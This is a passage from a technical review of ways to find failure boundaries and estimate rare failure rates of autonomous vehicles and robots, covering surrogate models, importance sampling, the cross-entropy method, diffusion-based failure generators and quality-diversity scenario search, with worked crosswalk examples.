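Mullins built such a method at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for engineers who test unmanned underwater vehicles at a US Navy range. It starts with a random batch of simulations. It then draws many candidate cases at random, gives each a score, runs the batch with the highest scores, and repeats. The score of a candidate x is

M(x) = σ_K(x)^g · d_K(x)^v,

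where σ_K measures how much the outcomes of the K nearest past tests differ, d_K is their average distance from x, and the exponents g and v set the balance between the two. For outcomes that fall into separate kinds, σ_K is the share of pairs that disagree. If three of the five nearest tests were collisions and two were stops, six of the ten pairs disagree, which gives 0.6. The score is high where neighbouring tests disagree and no test is close by.

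A second step finds the boundaries in the results. If the outcomes are continuous numbers, such as fuel used, a clustering algorithm called mean shift groups similar values, without needing the number of groups in advance. Another algorithm, DBSCAN, then splits each group into connected regions of test cases. On the crosswalk, this would separate the collisions at 31 m from those below 13.3 m, although the outcome is the same. Finally, the program finds each test's nearest neighbour with a different outcome and keeps the closest pairs, called boundary pairs because a boundary lies between the two tests.

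In the main study, a simulated vehicle had to survey three areas, surface during a set time window to transmit data, avoid obstacles and a forbidden zone, and return home. Mullins varied 18 parameters, including the start time, which determined the tidal current. He submitted a million runs chosen by a version of his rule and another million chosen by a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly. On average, the runs chosen by his rule were about 10% closer to a boundary.

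This gain is larger than it sounds, because in 18 dimensions the distances between points shrink very slowly as more points are added. By a rough scaling argument, sampling evenly would take (1/0.9)¹⁸, or about 6.7, times as many runs to get the same improvement. But the pairs were still not close in practical terms, since a distance of 0.01 on his scale corresponds to starting 27 minutes later or moving a barrier by 150 m.

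One pair of runs on either side of a boundary shows that a shorter transmission window can send the vehicle into a forbidden zone, which few engineers would guess. In both runs, the vehicle failed to get past a barrier. In the run with the shorter window, it stopped trying to pass it earlier and went off to transmit. This saved enough fuel to finish the survey, but the vehicle then got trapped between the barriers and the forbidden zone, and it cut through the zone to get home. In the other run, it stayed out of the zone but didn't complete the mission.

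The controller in this study was hand-written, and Mullins and his team made its decisions imperfect to get a more even mix of outcomes. The study therefore shows that the search works on a complicated black box, but not what the boundaries of a learned planner look like.

In November 2017, the team tested five boundary pairs in the water. The tidal data bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed didn't match the simulation either. Two pairs reproduced the simulated behaviour. A third showed the intended change, although the rest of the route differed. In the other two, both runs fell on the same side of the boundary until the team moved the cases further apart. The boundaries existed in the water, but not quite where they were in simulation. Choosing cases that are closer together locates the boundary more precisely in simulation, but it also makes it easier for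 a small simulator error to put both cases on the same side in a real trial.

Mullins used the same idea on robots that have fallen over. The boundary lies between arm positions in which the robot rests stably and those in which it tips, and the robot can use the tipping to right itself. On robots with one to three joints, his search needed about a tenth as many simulations as a grid. For this work he changed the score from a product to a sum, which matters for finding hidden failures. With pass/fail outcomes, the product is zero wherever the nearest tests all had the same outcome, however far away they are. If they all ended in stops, a test at 31 m would score zero with the product, but the sum would still increase with its distance from them.

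### Predicting tests that nobody has run

A *surrogate model* is a statistical model, fitted to past tests, that predicts the results of tests not yet run. It takes little compute, so the tester can query it thousands of times and run the simulator only on the most useful cases.

A *Gaussian process* is a popular choice because it also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats the unknown values at all points as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as the points get further apart. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use the correlation

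k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ),

where the length scale ℓ says how far the influence of a test reaches. A test fixes the value at its own point, and uncertainty grows with distance from it. With this correlation, the standard deviation halfway between two neighbouring tests a distance h apart is √tanh(h/2ℓ), if it is 1 far from any test.

Suppose ℓ = 10 m in the crosswalk example and the tester has also seen the car stop at 40 m and 60 m. The standard deviation is 0.25 at 13.1 m, halfway between the tests at 12.5 and 13.75 m, and 0.87 at 30 m, halfway between the stops at 20 and 40 m. A tester who only wants to reduce uncertainty would test at 30 m next, while one who wants to locate the known boundary more precisely would test at 13.1 m.

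An *acquisition rule* makes this choice by giving every untested case a score. Mullins also tried one based on a Gaussian process, which multiplies the steepness of the predicted outcome by the uncertainty. The boundary rule of Moss and colleagues adds two terms and takes account of how common each case is:

score(x) = [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt).

Here f̂(x) is the predicted probability of failure. Since a test only passes or fails, the method fits the Gaussian process to the log-odds of failure and converts its prediction back into a probability. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks at 0.25 on the predicted boundary, where failure and success look equally likely. The standard deviation σ̂ has a small weight, λ = 0.1. The last factor contains the operating distribution p, the round number t and a constant α. With α = 1, a pedestrian at 13.3 m has 0.4% of the weight of one at 40 m in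 the first round and 57% in the tenth. The search therefore begins with common situations and later covers the whole boundary.

Late in the search, when the last factor is close to 1, the score at 13.1 m is 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.28. At 30 m, the score is only 0.13 if the conversion is steep enough to give each tested point a predicted failure probability of 1% or 99%. More tests near 13.3 m won't change which point scores higher, because the first term alone keeps the boundary's score at 0.25. The rule does select points far from every test, where the surrogate has no information and predicts a 50% chance of failure, but it doesn't select 30 m once the tests at 20 and 40 m have both passed.

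### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues therefore combine the boundary rule with two others. Each round of their method, Bayesian safety validation, runs one test from each rule and refits the surrogate:

- the exploration rule picks the case with the highest σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), so it would test 30 m sooner or later;
- the boundary rule picks the case with the highest score in the formula above;
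- the failure rule draws a random case from the operating distribution, restricted to the region where f̂ + λσ̂ is at least 0.5.

After 30 rounds, the tester has 90 results and a map of predicted failures. For most-likely failure analysis, the tester reports the most probable failure among the results. To estimate the failure probability, the tester weights the map by the operating distribution.

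The three artificial test problems have two parameters each. The failure region has a single curved edge in one problem, consists of two separate squares in another, and consists of three separate rounded areas in the third. Moss and colleagues compared their method with plain random sampling and with population Monte Carlo, an adaptive sampling method, giving each of these two alternatives 252,500 samples per run. They report that their method estimated failure probabilities more accurately with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

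The real application was a neural network that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera image, for use in automatic landing. The tests varied the glide slope and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and each missed runway counted as a failure. The company Xwing was using the method to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. This example tests perception rather than planning and again has only two parameters, but it shows that the method can work on a trained network when each test gives only a pass or a fail.

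The surrogate's uncertainty at untested points depends on the assumed correlation. Suppose the exploration rule tests 30 m, half a metre below the band of failures, and the car stops. At 31 m, the correlation above leaves a standard deviation of about 0.4. Another common choice, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), assumes that outcomes vary smoothly, and with the same ℓ and the same tests it leaves less than 0.05. The surrogate then has little uncertainty left at 31 m, although the planner fails there.

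For a car that brakes by a formula, the smooth choice is reasonable and needs fewer tests. A network's behaviour can change abruptly, and the tests run so far may miss this. If the outcome varies smoothly across those tests, fitting ℓ to them gives a long length scale, which lowers the surrogate's uncertainty between them. Placing some tests at random helps guard against this because their placement doesn't depend on the surrogate being right.

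### Mixing cheap and expensive simulations

Simulators differ in cost as well as accuracy. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, let the acquisition rule choose which simulator to use as well as which case to run. Their goal is to estimate the accident rate, and they object that earlier boundary rules are empirical and can't guarantee that this estimate improves as fast as possible. They measure the remaining uncertainty by

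U = ∫ √(P(x)(1 − P(x))) · p(x) dx,

where P(x) is the surrogate's probability of an accident in case x. The square root is 0.5 where an accident is as likely as not. Where the prediction lies two standard deviations from the accident threshold, it is 0.15. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the parts of the boundary that traffic often reaches, and the rule places its tests where they reduce U most.

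With two simulators, the rule divides the expected reduction in U by the time the run takes. If a detailed run takes 25 seconds and a coarse one takes 5, the coarse run is the better choice whenever its expected reduction in U is more than a fifth of the detailed run's. On the crosswalk, a coarse simulation with a clearance error of half a metre is accurate enough to show that the car stops at 20 m, but not to show whether it stops at 13.5 m, so detailed runs are most useful near the boundary.

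Gong and colleagues tested this on a scenario in which a car cuts in ahead of the tested car, varying the initial gap and how fast it closes. Using two simulators halved the computation needed for similar accuracy. Both simulators ran the same hand-written car-following formula, but one used longer time steps, so its results were probably close to the other's. Gong and colleagues also suggest pairing CARLA with SUMO, a simpler traffic simulator. That would not work for a planner that drives from camera images, because SUMO does not produce them.

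Testers can also replace the vehicle's controller with a faster copy. Mullins trained a small network to imitate an underwater vehicle's controller, using 250 scenarios with seven parameters. The copy ran more than a hundred times faster, and 86.8% of its boundary regions matched those of the real controller. About 95% of the scenarios in which the two produced different outcomes lay near a boundary. Because the copy is least reliable near boundaries, where accuracy matters most here, he proposes using it to find likely boundaries and then running the real controller on about 100 cases there.

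### Surrogate methods from 2025

Two methods from 2025 are designed for problems with more parameters than a Gaussian process handles well. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *ITEM*, which repeatedly splits the space of test cases into smaller boxes and chooses which box to test next. A box that contains both safe and hazardous results must contain a boundary, so ITEM gives it a bonus. The bonus shrinks as the results in the box get closer to the threshold between safe and hazardous.

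A search that uses this bonus from the start could use all its tests on the first boundary it finds. Wu and colleagues therefore switch the bonus off at random, with probability 1 − N/k after N tests. If k is 1,000, the search uses the bonus 10% of the time after 100 tests and always after 1,000. They report that the method identifies hazardous regions of any shape, whether there are few or many parameters. It describes these regions as boxes, whose size is easy to calculate, but it needs many small boxes to fit a slanted or curved boundary such as the crosswalk's, where the stopping distance depends on speed.

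Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a neural network trained to predict the failures of a stand-in agent. They correct its predictions as results from the real agent come in. When they have many tests, they retrain the network. With only a few, they just adjust how they weight its predictions. This gives the search for failures a head start, which is valuable when failures are rarer than one in a million, because random tests would provide almost no examples to learn from.

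The stand-in may not share the real planner's faults, so a fraction ε of the tests is drawn from the operating distribution. The rest come from the cases that the network rates as dangerous. Yang and colleagues point out that this covers all failure states with probability one, but that holds only if testing goes on forever. With ε = 0.1 and a network that predicts no danger around 31 m, it takes about 377 tests on average to hit the crosswalk's band of failures, compared with about 38 for purely random testing.

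### Many parameters and random outcomes

Testing only near boundaries saves less work when a situation has many parameters than it does in the crosswalk example. A boundary is a point when there is one parameter, but a nine-dimensional surface when there are ten. If each of the ten parameters takes ten values, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and even a flat boundary can pass through 10⁹ of them. A search that tests only those combinations still has to run a tenth of the tests in the full grid.

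In Mullins's results on artificial functions, adding a third parameter multiplied the number of tests needed to converge by about 24. His nearest-neighbour rule went from 500 tests to 12,100, and sampling evenly went from 1,100 to 26,200. His rule needed about half as many tests in both cases, but the number grew just as fast. The Gaussian process has the further problem that its computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests.

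Often only a few of the parameters matter. When Mullins added up to ten irrelevant parameters to the three-parameter function, the precision of his basic rule fell by about 90%. The precision of an improved version fell by only about 15%. That version estimates each parameter's importance from the results so far and gives less weight to the unimportant ones when it measures distances. He used it on the 18-parameter mission. However, it may wrongly discount a parameter that matters only in a small region the search has not reached. For example, if low sun blinds the car's camera only when the road is wet, the sun's height will seem irrelevant in early tests on dry roads.

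If the planner or the surroundings involve chance, the boundary becomes a zone in which either outcome can occur. Halving works poorly here because a single lucky stop at 12.5 m would make the tester discard everything above it, including the true boundary, and no later test would correct the mistake. A surrogate can instead fit a failure probability to all the results. When outcomes are noisy, Moss and colleagues suggest drawing test cases at random in proportion to their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

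Mullins tested two kinds of noise. As he widened the noisy zone around the boundary, his search gradually became less focused, until it did no better than even sampling. Errors that could occur anywhere harmed the search more, because each stray result looked like a new boundary. Its performance dropped steeply as the error rate rose to 10%, though it remained better than even sampling.

He also found a boundary that was hard to see in pass/fail scores. He ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random currents and drift in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. In one scenario, the vehicle turned back early in some runs because it estimated that it had too little fuel, and carried on in others. It got home safely half the time and hit an obstacle on the way back the other half. The mission success score varied less here than in other places where the vehicle barely reached or barely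 missed its survey area, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied most where the decision to turn back changed.

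## How can chosen tests give a failure rate?

At 10 m/s, the crosswalk car hits the pedestrian in 0.043% of encounters, or about one in 2,300. A tester who concentrates on the boundary by placing pedestrians evenly between 10 m and 16.7 m away will see a collision in half the tests, mostly because of the distances chosen.

Random tests from the operating distribution avoid this problem, but they are slow. A tester needs about 100 collisions to estimate the rate to within 10%, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Getting 100 collisions takes about 233,000 tests. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer tests. The tester draws most cases from dangerous regions, then corrects for how much more often those cases came up in the tests than they would in use.

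### Weighting the failures

Let p(x) be the probability density of test case x in the operating distribution, and q(x) its density in the distribution that the tester draws from. Each test gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure probability after N tests is

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ),

where F(x) is 1 if the planner fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. If q makes a case ten times as common as it is in use, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. The average of w·F under q is ∫ q (p/q) F dx = ∫ p F dx, which is the true failure probability P. The estimate is therefore right on average for any q that can produce every possible failure.

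Suppose the tester draws the pedestrian's distance d from a normal distribution centred on 13.3 m instead of 40 m, with the same standard deviation of 8 m. About half the tests end in a collision. A collision at 13.3 m has a weight of 0.0039, and one at 10 m has a weight of 0.00096, because pedestrians appear at 10 m less often in use. The collisions' weights average 0.00086. Since about half the tests are collisions, the estimated failure rate is half of that, 0.00043, which is correct.

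The variance of the estimate is

Var(P̂) = (1/N) [∫ (p(x)²/q(x)) F(x) dx − P²].

The bracketed term is 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ here. For random testing it is P(1 − P), or 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, 620 times as large. About 380 weighted tests therefore give the same precision as 233,000 random ones.

The ideal q is the failure distribution itself. Every test then fails and every weight equals P, so the variance is zero and a single test gives the exact answer. Computing those weights requires knowing P in advance, so in practice a tester can only try to get close to this q. Importance sampling counts only failures that occurred in a test, whereas Bayesian safety validation gets its rate from a surrogate's map of failures, so mistakes in the map directly affect the rate.

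### A region that the tests never reach

Suppose again that the car also fails to brake for pedestrians who appear between 59 and 61 m away, which happens in 0.44% of encounters, so the true failure rate is 0.49%. The sampling distribution centred on 13.3 m produces a pedestrian in that range about once in 226 million tests, so a tester who runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly see none. The estimate will be about 0.043%, with a standard error of only 6% of that value, although the true rate is about eleven times the estimate.

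The estimate is still right on average, because one test in 226 million produces a collision at 60 m, and its weight of about a million makes up for all the tests that missed it. Until that collision turns up, the results look exactly like those of a car without the fault. The tester computes the standard error from the same tests, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share α of the tests from the dangerous region and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α).

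With α = 0.5 on the crosswalk, 500 of the 1,000 tests are ordinary encounters, and the chance that at least one falls between 59 and 61 m is 89%. A collision there would have a weight of almost 2, while every collision at short distance has a weight below 0.008, so the tester could hardly overlook it. However, reaching a standard error of 10% on the short-distance collisions now takes about 850 tests instead of 380. The mixture also does little to reveal a missed failure that occurs once in a million encounters, since 500 ordinary tests would almost never include it.

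Because the weights have a cap, Dietrich and colleagues can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with confidence 1 − β for any number of tests:

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the cap on the weights. The last term accounts for large-weight failures that have not turned up yet, and it means the bound needs many tests to become tight. For the crosswalk with α = 0.5, 1,000 tests give a 95% bound of about 1.8%, while the rule of three gives 0.3% after 1,000 random tests without a failure. The weighted bound becomes tighter than the rule of three's only after about 250,000 tests.

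In Dietrich and colleagues' own experiments, weighting the tests helped clearly in one case and slightly in the other. In the first, a car had to brake behind another car. A simplified model had marked some starting conditions as safe by assuming that the car brakes at 8 m/s², but the tests assumed 3 m/s². The true failure rate was 0.845%, and the weighted bound approached it much faster than the bound from random tests. In the second, a quadrotor drone had to stay within a range of heights. A Gaussian process had learned where failures occur but missed some. After a million simulations, the bound was 1.38% with weighting and 1.43% without, for a true rate of about 1.37%. Neither system used a learned planner. Both failed in more than one case in 120, so the experiments don't show how the bound performs on very rare failures.

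### The cross-entropy method

The centre of 13.3 m came from the stopping formula, which the tester does not know. The tester can instead use the *cross-entropy method* to find a good sampling distribution from test results alone.

1. Draw a batch of tests from the current sampling distribution, starting with the operating distribution.
2. Keep the 10% that came closest to failure. If more than 10% failed, keep all the failures.
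3. Weight the kept tests by p/q and fit a new sampling distribution to them.
4. Repeat until the distribution stops changing.

In the crosswalk example, the standard deviation is fixed at 8 m. In the first round, the tester keeps the tests where the pedestrian is closer than 29.7 m, and the centre moves from 40 m to 26.0 m. In the second, the cut-off is 15.7 m and the centre moves to 13.5 m. In the third, more than 10% of the tests are collisions, and the centre moves to 11.2 m. It stays there because 11.2 m is the average distance in a real collision. Without the weights in step 3, the centre would keep moving towards closer and less likely pedestrians.

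In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to two learned driving systems, one using laser scans and the other using mainly camera images. The tested car shared a 2 km stretch of a Californian motorway with five simulated cars, which were controlled by neural networks that had learned to imitate recorded drivers. The search could adjust about 500 numbers, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 network weights that made the five cars drive more or less aggressively. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

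The search learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling for the laser-based system, and up to 18 times as many for the camera-based one. The gain is much smaller than in the crosswalk example, where the share of collisions rises from one in 2,300 to about half, but that example has only one parameter.

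The cross-entropy estimates for the camera-based system may be too low. They were below the random-sampling estimates at all four thresholds, and at one threshold the estimate was less than half as large (0.019% against 0.043%). O'Kelly and colleagues consider the cross-entropy estimates better calibrated because they vary less, but a sampling distribution that misses some failures would also give low estimates that vary little. The gap may instead be due to chance, since the same runs were used for all four thresholds.

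### Weights that multiply over time

In a long run, other road users act at every time step, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences compound. If each of 100 disturbances is 5% more likely in the tests than in use, the run has a weight of 0.0076. If each is 10% more likely, the weight is about 100 times smaller. A few runs with large weights can then largely determine the estimate.

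*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) keeps most of the ratios at exactly 1 by having the surrounding cars follow a model of recorded human driving nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and only these moments change the weight.

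Training this network by ordinary reinforcement learning is hard because almost nothing in normal traffic is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the moments when a crash was a realistic prospect within about a second, and joined them together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network was trained only to cause crashes on a three-lane motorway, this removed 80.5% of the training runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The same learning algorithm made no progress when trained on the full data.

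To check the estimates, the researchers simulated 234 million ordinary drives of 400 m on a two-lane motorway. The tested car crashed in about one in 6.3 million of them. With trained adversaries, it crashed in one in 310 drives. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives with the adversaries instead of 190 million ordinary ones, about 2,100 times fewer. On other simulated roads, the number of drives fell by a factor of about 900 to 2,400.

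They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, on a motorway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the real car's software, so the car could crash into them without damage. The estimates took 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban track. Reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests. The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster comes from these two results.

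The simulated result is more convincing than the track results, because nobody could run millions of ordinary drives with the real car to check the latter. An estimate that settles after 156 tests could still be wrong if the adversaries never tried the manoeuvres that this car handles worst. Feng and colleagues saw a similar problem in simulation, where the estimated crash rate was too low when they trained the adversaries on data that the adversaries had collected themselves. They could tell only because they had ordinary drives for comparison, and they fixed the problem by collecting the training data with a policy that did not change.

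### Proposals that depend on the current state

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer instead let the sampling distribution depend on the system's current state. Two small neural networks take in that state and return the mean and spread of the next disturbance. If a pendulum is already leaning left, for example, the networks can make a push to the left more likely.

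Training uses Metropolis–Hastings, the algorithm RoCUS uses. The networks propose whole runs and learn to make the disturbances in accepted runs more probable. As in RoCUS, each run gets a smooth score instead of being classed only as hitting or missing the target.

The tests covered a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an F-16's system for avoiding the ground. The car and the pendulum followed hand-written rules. Failures occurred in two to seven runs per 100,000. The baselines were random sampling, a cross-entropy method with one fixed distribution per time step, and an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. Each method got 50,000 simulations. The table gives the average error over ten trials and its spread, with the error as a percentage of the true rate.

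| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | −39 ± 99 | 15 ± 36 | 30 ± 55 | 39 ± 88 |
| Cross-entropy | −54 ± 5 | −22 ± 11 | −18 ± 50 | 63 ± 175 |
| Reinforcement learning | −41 ± 28 | −26 ± 55 | −91 ± 10 | −91 ± 45 |
| State-dependent | −4 ± 6 | −2 ± 13 | −5 ± 27 | 6 ± 10 |

The cross-entropy method missed a region of failures in the pendulum experiment. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method sampled falls in only one direction. Its estimate was about half the true failure rate in every trial, with a spread of only five percentage points. Someone who saw only those ten trials would have trusted its estimates far more than those from random sampling, which varied widely.

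The state-dependent method found both directions. Its remaining error on the pendulum is too small to interpret because the "true" rate is uncertain by about 7%, having been estimated from only about 200 failures in ten million random runs.

### Diffusion models that generate failures

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits badly when there are several kinds of failure. A *diffusion model*, the type of neural network behind many image generators, can represent much more complicated distributions. It turns random noise into a sample in many small steps.

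Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained diffusion models to generate sensor errors that make a car crash at a four-way junction. The tested car follows a hand-written rule for speeding up and slowing down, and one other car approaches from the south, north, west or east. In each run, the tested car measures the other car's position and velocity 23 times, and each measurement has four errors, so the model generates 92 numbers. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with the generated errors, kept the 10% of runs in which the cars came closest together, trained the model on them, and asked it for errors that would bring the cars even closer in the next round. This resembles the cross-entropy method, their baseline, but the distribution of errors can take almost any shape.

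For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran about 770 million random simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks and collected more than 1,000 crashes for each direction. They evaluated the generated runs with three measures. The crash share is the fraction of generated runs that end in a crash. They call this the failure rate, but it describes the generator, not the car. Density measures how closely the generated runs match the common kinds of crash, and can exceed 1. Coverage, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the variety among the crashes found by random simulation the generated runs capture. Where a table cell has two values, the first is for the diffusion model and the second is for the cross-entropy method.

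| Other car from | Car's actual crash rate | Crash share | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3%, 0% | 0.90, none | 0.80, none |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48%, 1.30% | 0.96, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.48 |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94%, 0.69% | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.24 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.60%, 1.38% | 0.89, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.38 |

The diffusion model did best where crashes were rarest. With the other car coming from the south, a fifth of its runs ended in a crash, about 150,000 times the rate under random sampling, while the cross-entropy method found no crashes. With the other car coming from the north, its crash rate was only six times that of random sampling, and training took 90 hours on one graphics card. Random sampling needed only 2.5 million of its 770 million simulations for that direction, so the cluster finished them in under two hours if all simulations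 took equally long.

The coverage of 0.43 for cars from the west means the model missed much of the variety among those crashes. It still did better than the cross-entropy method, which produced no crashes from two prominent groups.

Wang and colleagues didn't use the generated crashes to estimate a failure rate. That would require the weight p/q, and a diffusion model doesn't directly provide q, the density of a sample under the model. The same sample can arise through countless sequences of intermediate steps, and q is the sum over all of them. For now, the method is better suited to showing engineers the range of possible crashes than to calculating how often they happen.

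### Using generated failures to drive more safely

A planner can also use a failure generator while it drives. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the 1,000-step generator's output in one step, which cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds.

At each moment, the planner generates 200 sequences of sensor errors for the current situation and simulates each one. It keeps the 40 runs in which the cars come closest to each other. It computes the accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from every position the other car takes in those 40 runs. Close to the junction, where the generator no longer works, the planner reuses the last batch and chooses the most cautious acceleration.

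In 130,000 simulations of each, the new planner crashed 11 times and the hand-written rule 29 times. Chance alone would produce such a large advantage only about twice in 1,000 experiments. However, the new planner failed to reach its destination within the time limit in 85.6% of runs, and the hand-written rule in 86.7%, so neither was practical for crossing a junction.

Speeding up the generator also reduced variety, with coverage for cars from the north falling from 0.90 to 0.20. The generated crashes are those of the old rule, because that rule controls both cars in the simulations. The generator therefore hasn't learned any failures specific to the new planner. Estimating the new planner's crash rate with importance sampling would require a sampling distribution fitted to that planner.

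### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Every weight has the operating distribution p(x) in its numerator, so an error in that distribution carries over into the estimated failure rate, and running more tests doesn't remove it. In the crosswalk example, using a standard deviation of 9 m instead of 8 m raises the failure probability from 0.043% to 0.15%.

The estimated failure rate can be wrong even when the mean and standard deviation are right. Suppose the distances still have a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 8 m, but follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. The failure probability is then 0.38%, nine times as high as with the normal curve. Records of real encounters may not reveal the difference, because even with the heavier tails there is a 46% chance that none of 200 measured pedestrians appeared closer than 13.3 m.

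For this reason, O'Kelly and colleagues say that the failure rate is meaningful only to the extent that the operating distribution can be estimated. They add that a search based on a poor distribution can still find dangerous situations. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV explains the work of Dietrich and colleagues for a general audience and says that the guarantee is conditional on the operating distribution and the simulator.

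The experiments differ in how close their distributions come to real use. Feng and colleagues based their distribution on large sets of recorded driving, but it covers only other vehicles and road layout, so their crash rates don't account for weather. Dietrich and colleagues gave every starting condition of the braking car the same probability, so their 0.845% is not the crash rate of any actual road. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of sensor noise to get a workable number of crashes. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that dense reinforcement learning would also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, but testers would first need a comparable record of what those machines encounter in normal use.

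Importance sampling makes it easy to check how much the failure rate depends on the assumed distribution p. The rollouts don't depend on p, so a tester can keep them and recompute only the weights. The same 1,000 crosswalk tests give a failure rate of about 0.043% with the original normal curve, 0.15% with the wider one and 0.38% with the heavy tails. A tester who reports only the first figure, with its standard error of 6%, leaves out most of the uncertainty. But reweighting can't account for conditions that were not in any test, such as ice on the crosswalk.

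## How are tests chosen when people are close to the robot?

*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a robot arm that helps its owner steam vegetables. The owner empties the boiling water into the sink, and the arm puts the pot back on the stove. Suppose this works well for every participant in a user study, and the arm is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the owner gets distracted and forgets to empty the pot. The arm reaches its torque limits as it stretches towards the stove, and it drops the pot of boiling water. The accident happens only when the reach is long and the owner forgets, so a tester has to vary the kitchen and the person together.

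The pedestrian on the crosswalk was a simple input because the car had no influence on where the pedestrian appeared. Someone working beside a robot arm responds to what it does. They may reach past it when it hesitates and step back when it swings towards them. A recording of their movements can't respond to the arm, so the test case has to contain a rule for how the person responds, with adjustable numbers for qualities such as speed or clumsiness. The simulator uses this rule to work out the person's actions during the run.

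Testers can try mild failures on volunteers. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a robot on a hospital crash cart directed participants to items in its drawers with spoken instructions and visual clues. A hidden operator controlled the robot and made it fail deliberately in four of each participant's five trials. Testers can't run such a study with failures that could seriously hurt someone, such as spilling boiling water. Rare failures are also hard to find this way. If 50 volunteers each work with a robot 20 times, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 interactions has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

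### Keeping the worst case of each kind

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) looks for failures of a robot arm that a user steers with a joystick. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how clumsy a user can be before the arm fails, and how far apart two objects must be for the arm to identify which one the user wants. Random sampling from a model of the user mostly shows the expected behaviour. A search for the single worst case tends to return a user who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen.

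They used *MAP-Elites*, one of the *quality diversity* algorithms, which look for a varied collection of high-scoring cases instead of one best case.

1. Choose a score for how badly a run went, and a few *descriptors*, which are measurable features that should vary, such as the distance between two objects.
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
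3. Run some random test cases, put each one in the cell that matches its descriptors, and keep only the worst case in each cell.
4. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its test case and change the copy slightly.
5. Run the copy and find its cell. If that cell is empty, or holds a case that went less badly, the copy takes the place.
6. Repeat from step 4 until the budget runs out.

The resulting collection is called the *archive*. The search compares each test case only with others in the same cell, so copies of one severe failure cannot displace a milder failure in another cell. The search spreads because a changed copy of a test case often falls in a neighbouring cell.

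On the crosswalk, an optimiser that starts at 40 m and keeps reducing the clearance misses the fault between 59 and 61 m. MAP-Elites divides the distance into 10 m cells and keeps the worst case it has found in each, including the cell from 60 to 70 m. Shorter distances leave less clearance, so the case in that cell moves down towards 60 m and reaches the fault. Having a cell edge at 60 m helps, but the algorithm would have tested that range anyway.

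### Shared control of an arm

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested two published, hand-written algorithms that help a user steer a robot arm to a bottle on a table with a joystick. *Hindsight optimisation* uses the joystick commands to update the probability that the user wants each bottle, and moves the arm to reduce the expected remaining cost. *Linear policy blending* takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's own.

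The main experiments tested hindsight optimisation. Each test case consisted of the bottles' positions and five numbers for the simulated user. The user steered along a straight line to the target bottle, except that five points on the line were shifted sideways, and the five numbers were the sizes of these shifts, up to 5 cm each. The user always pushed towards the next point, and pushed harder the further away it was. The score was the time taken to reach the bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds.

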